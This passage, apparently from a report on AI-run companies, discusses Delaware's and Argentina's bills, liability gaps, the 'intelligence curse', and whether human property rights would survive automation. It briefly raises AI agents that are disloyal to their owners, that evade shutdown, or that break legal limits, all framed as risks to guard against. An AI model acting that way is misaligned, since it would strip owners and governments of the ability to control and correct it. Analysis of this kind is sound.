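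Arbel and colleagues also respond to the worry that A-corps would speed up disempowerment. They argue that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. Voters could ban AI from critical industries, or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record. These measures could work even if AI weren't loyal to its owners, but only if governments still answered to voters and could enforce their decisions.

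Delaware is considering a similar entity, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would let AI agents manage AICs in a 30-month trial. Each AIC's sole owner would have to be an organisation, so people could own an AIC only indirectly. The owner would have to keep the company adequately funded and swear that it could shut the agent down. A committee chaired by the Secretary of State would decide which companies to admit to the trial.

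*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the bill was still a draft in November 2026 and would exempt from public disclosure many of the records that companies submit. This exemption would make it harder for outsiders to learn whether owners really could stop their agents, one of the most useful things the trial could establish. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) notes that Patibanda-Sanchez would help run the trial and that Nay's firm helped design it.

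Argentina's government wants to go further, and in 2026 it sent Congress a bill that would make human shareholders optional, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). A person would still have to sign certain documents for the company, and its founder would have unlimited liability for its initial obligations. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* reports that existing Argentine law doesn't let non-human agents form companies. If the bill passed, enterprises without owners could legally exist, and people's share of wealth could then shrink as it did in the previous section's example.

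Milei argues that legal status would protect the public, because anyone cheated by an AI could claim against the company's assets. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that removing an accountable human would create a gap in liability, since nobody can imprison an AI. Milei answers that bankruptcy would be like death for an AI company, so it should be more careful than a human executive. This assumes that the AI behaves as if it wanted the company to survive.

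Milei's argument also fails if the company has few assets. Zucca points out that AI companies would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide a business among many of them. A business with $10 million could become 1,000 companies with $10,000 each. If one of them did $5 million of damage, the victims could recover only $10,000.

Other people want to rule out legal status for AI. Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky legislator, is proposing a law to confirm that AI can't be a person or shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that granting personhood to today's AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. A ban would keep machines from owning wealth openly, but it would do less about an AI that ran a company for owners who had stopped paying attention.

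### If the state no longer needs workers

Property rights last only while a state enforces them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states protect their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, work in government, serve in the army and mostly obey the law without being forced. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If machines did all this work, a government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens.

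Redistribution could make people more dependent on the state. The state now relies on workers' taxes, but people without wages would rely on its payments, which a government could threaten to withhold. Taxing machines to support people may therefore give them enough income while leaving them with less control.

Drago and Laine compare this future with countries that depend on oil or minerals. They call the danger the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse". Resource-rich countries tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil has less reason to build schools, because it doesn't need a skilled population to tax.

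Resource-rich countries have a mixed record of looking after their people. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two poor autocracies that each went on to earn slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers spend on the public when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

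Norway is the most encouraging case. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian, and the country is among the richest and happiest in the world. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

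Oil states are an imperfect guide to an economy run by machines. Norway has succeeded, but it gets only about 30% of its government revenue from oil and still needs its workers, so it doesn't show that a democracy could do without them. Equatorial Guinea's failure doesn't show that an established democracy would abandon its people, because the country was already an autocracy. Still, the evidence suggests that good institutions matter more than the source of the money, and that it helps to have them before the money arrives.

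Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Drago and Laine would see a rise towards the levels of oil states, such as Saudi Arabia's 75%, as a sign that governments were becoming less dependent on their people.

### Retirees, courts and voters

Retirees show that people can keep their property without working. Younger people could easily overpower them and take their homes and pensions, but the law prevents it. Everybody is in a similar position, since any one person is far weaker than the rest of society. If people without jobs can rely on the law today, perhaps all of humanity could rely on it later.

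But the people who protect retirees expect to grow old themselves, and many have elderly parents. Retirees also vote. These reasons for protecting retirees would not lead machines to protect human owners. The comparison with retirees therefore holds only if people continue to direct the courts and the police, or if the machines that replace judges and officers follow the law. The government's AI would have to obey legitimate orders and refuse unlawful ones, but not every company's AI would have to obey its shareholders.

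Arbel and colleagues offer a reply that relies less on obedience. They argue that AI-run companies would have their own reasons to defend the legal order, because they would profit from trade, which needs enforceable contracts and secure property. Human owners could benefit from the same courts. But a legal system can protect companies' contracts with one another and still neglect small owners who have nothing to offer in return.

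Researchers also disagree about how likely the political danger is. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes AGI concentrating the world economy and breaking democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very damaging outcome. Kulveit and colleagues think ordinary incentives already push towards disempowerment. Neither view is based on a calculated probability.

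Voters and courts can limit what organisations hand to machines. They can require human directors, give employees a right to appeal to a person, or make owners prove they can shut an AI down. These limits can work even if an AI would otherwise break them, as long as people can detect violations and still control the means of enforcement. They are probably easier to introduce while governments need workers' taxes and armies need human soldiers, because citizens can then bargain by withholding taxes or military service.

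Competition between countries makes some limits much harder to maintain than others. A country acting alone can require human directors and may lose only some business to places with looser rules. If it keeps machines out of its army while a hostile neighbour doesn't, it may lose a war, so limits on military AI would probably need a treaty that lets each side check that the other is complying.
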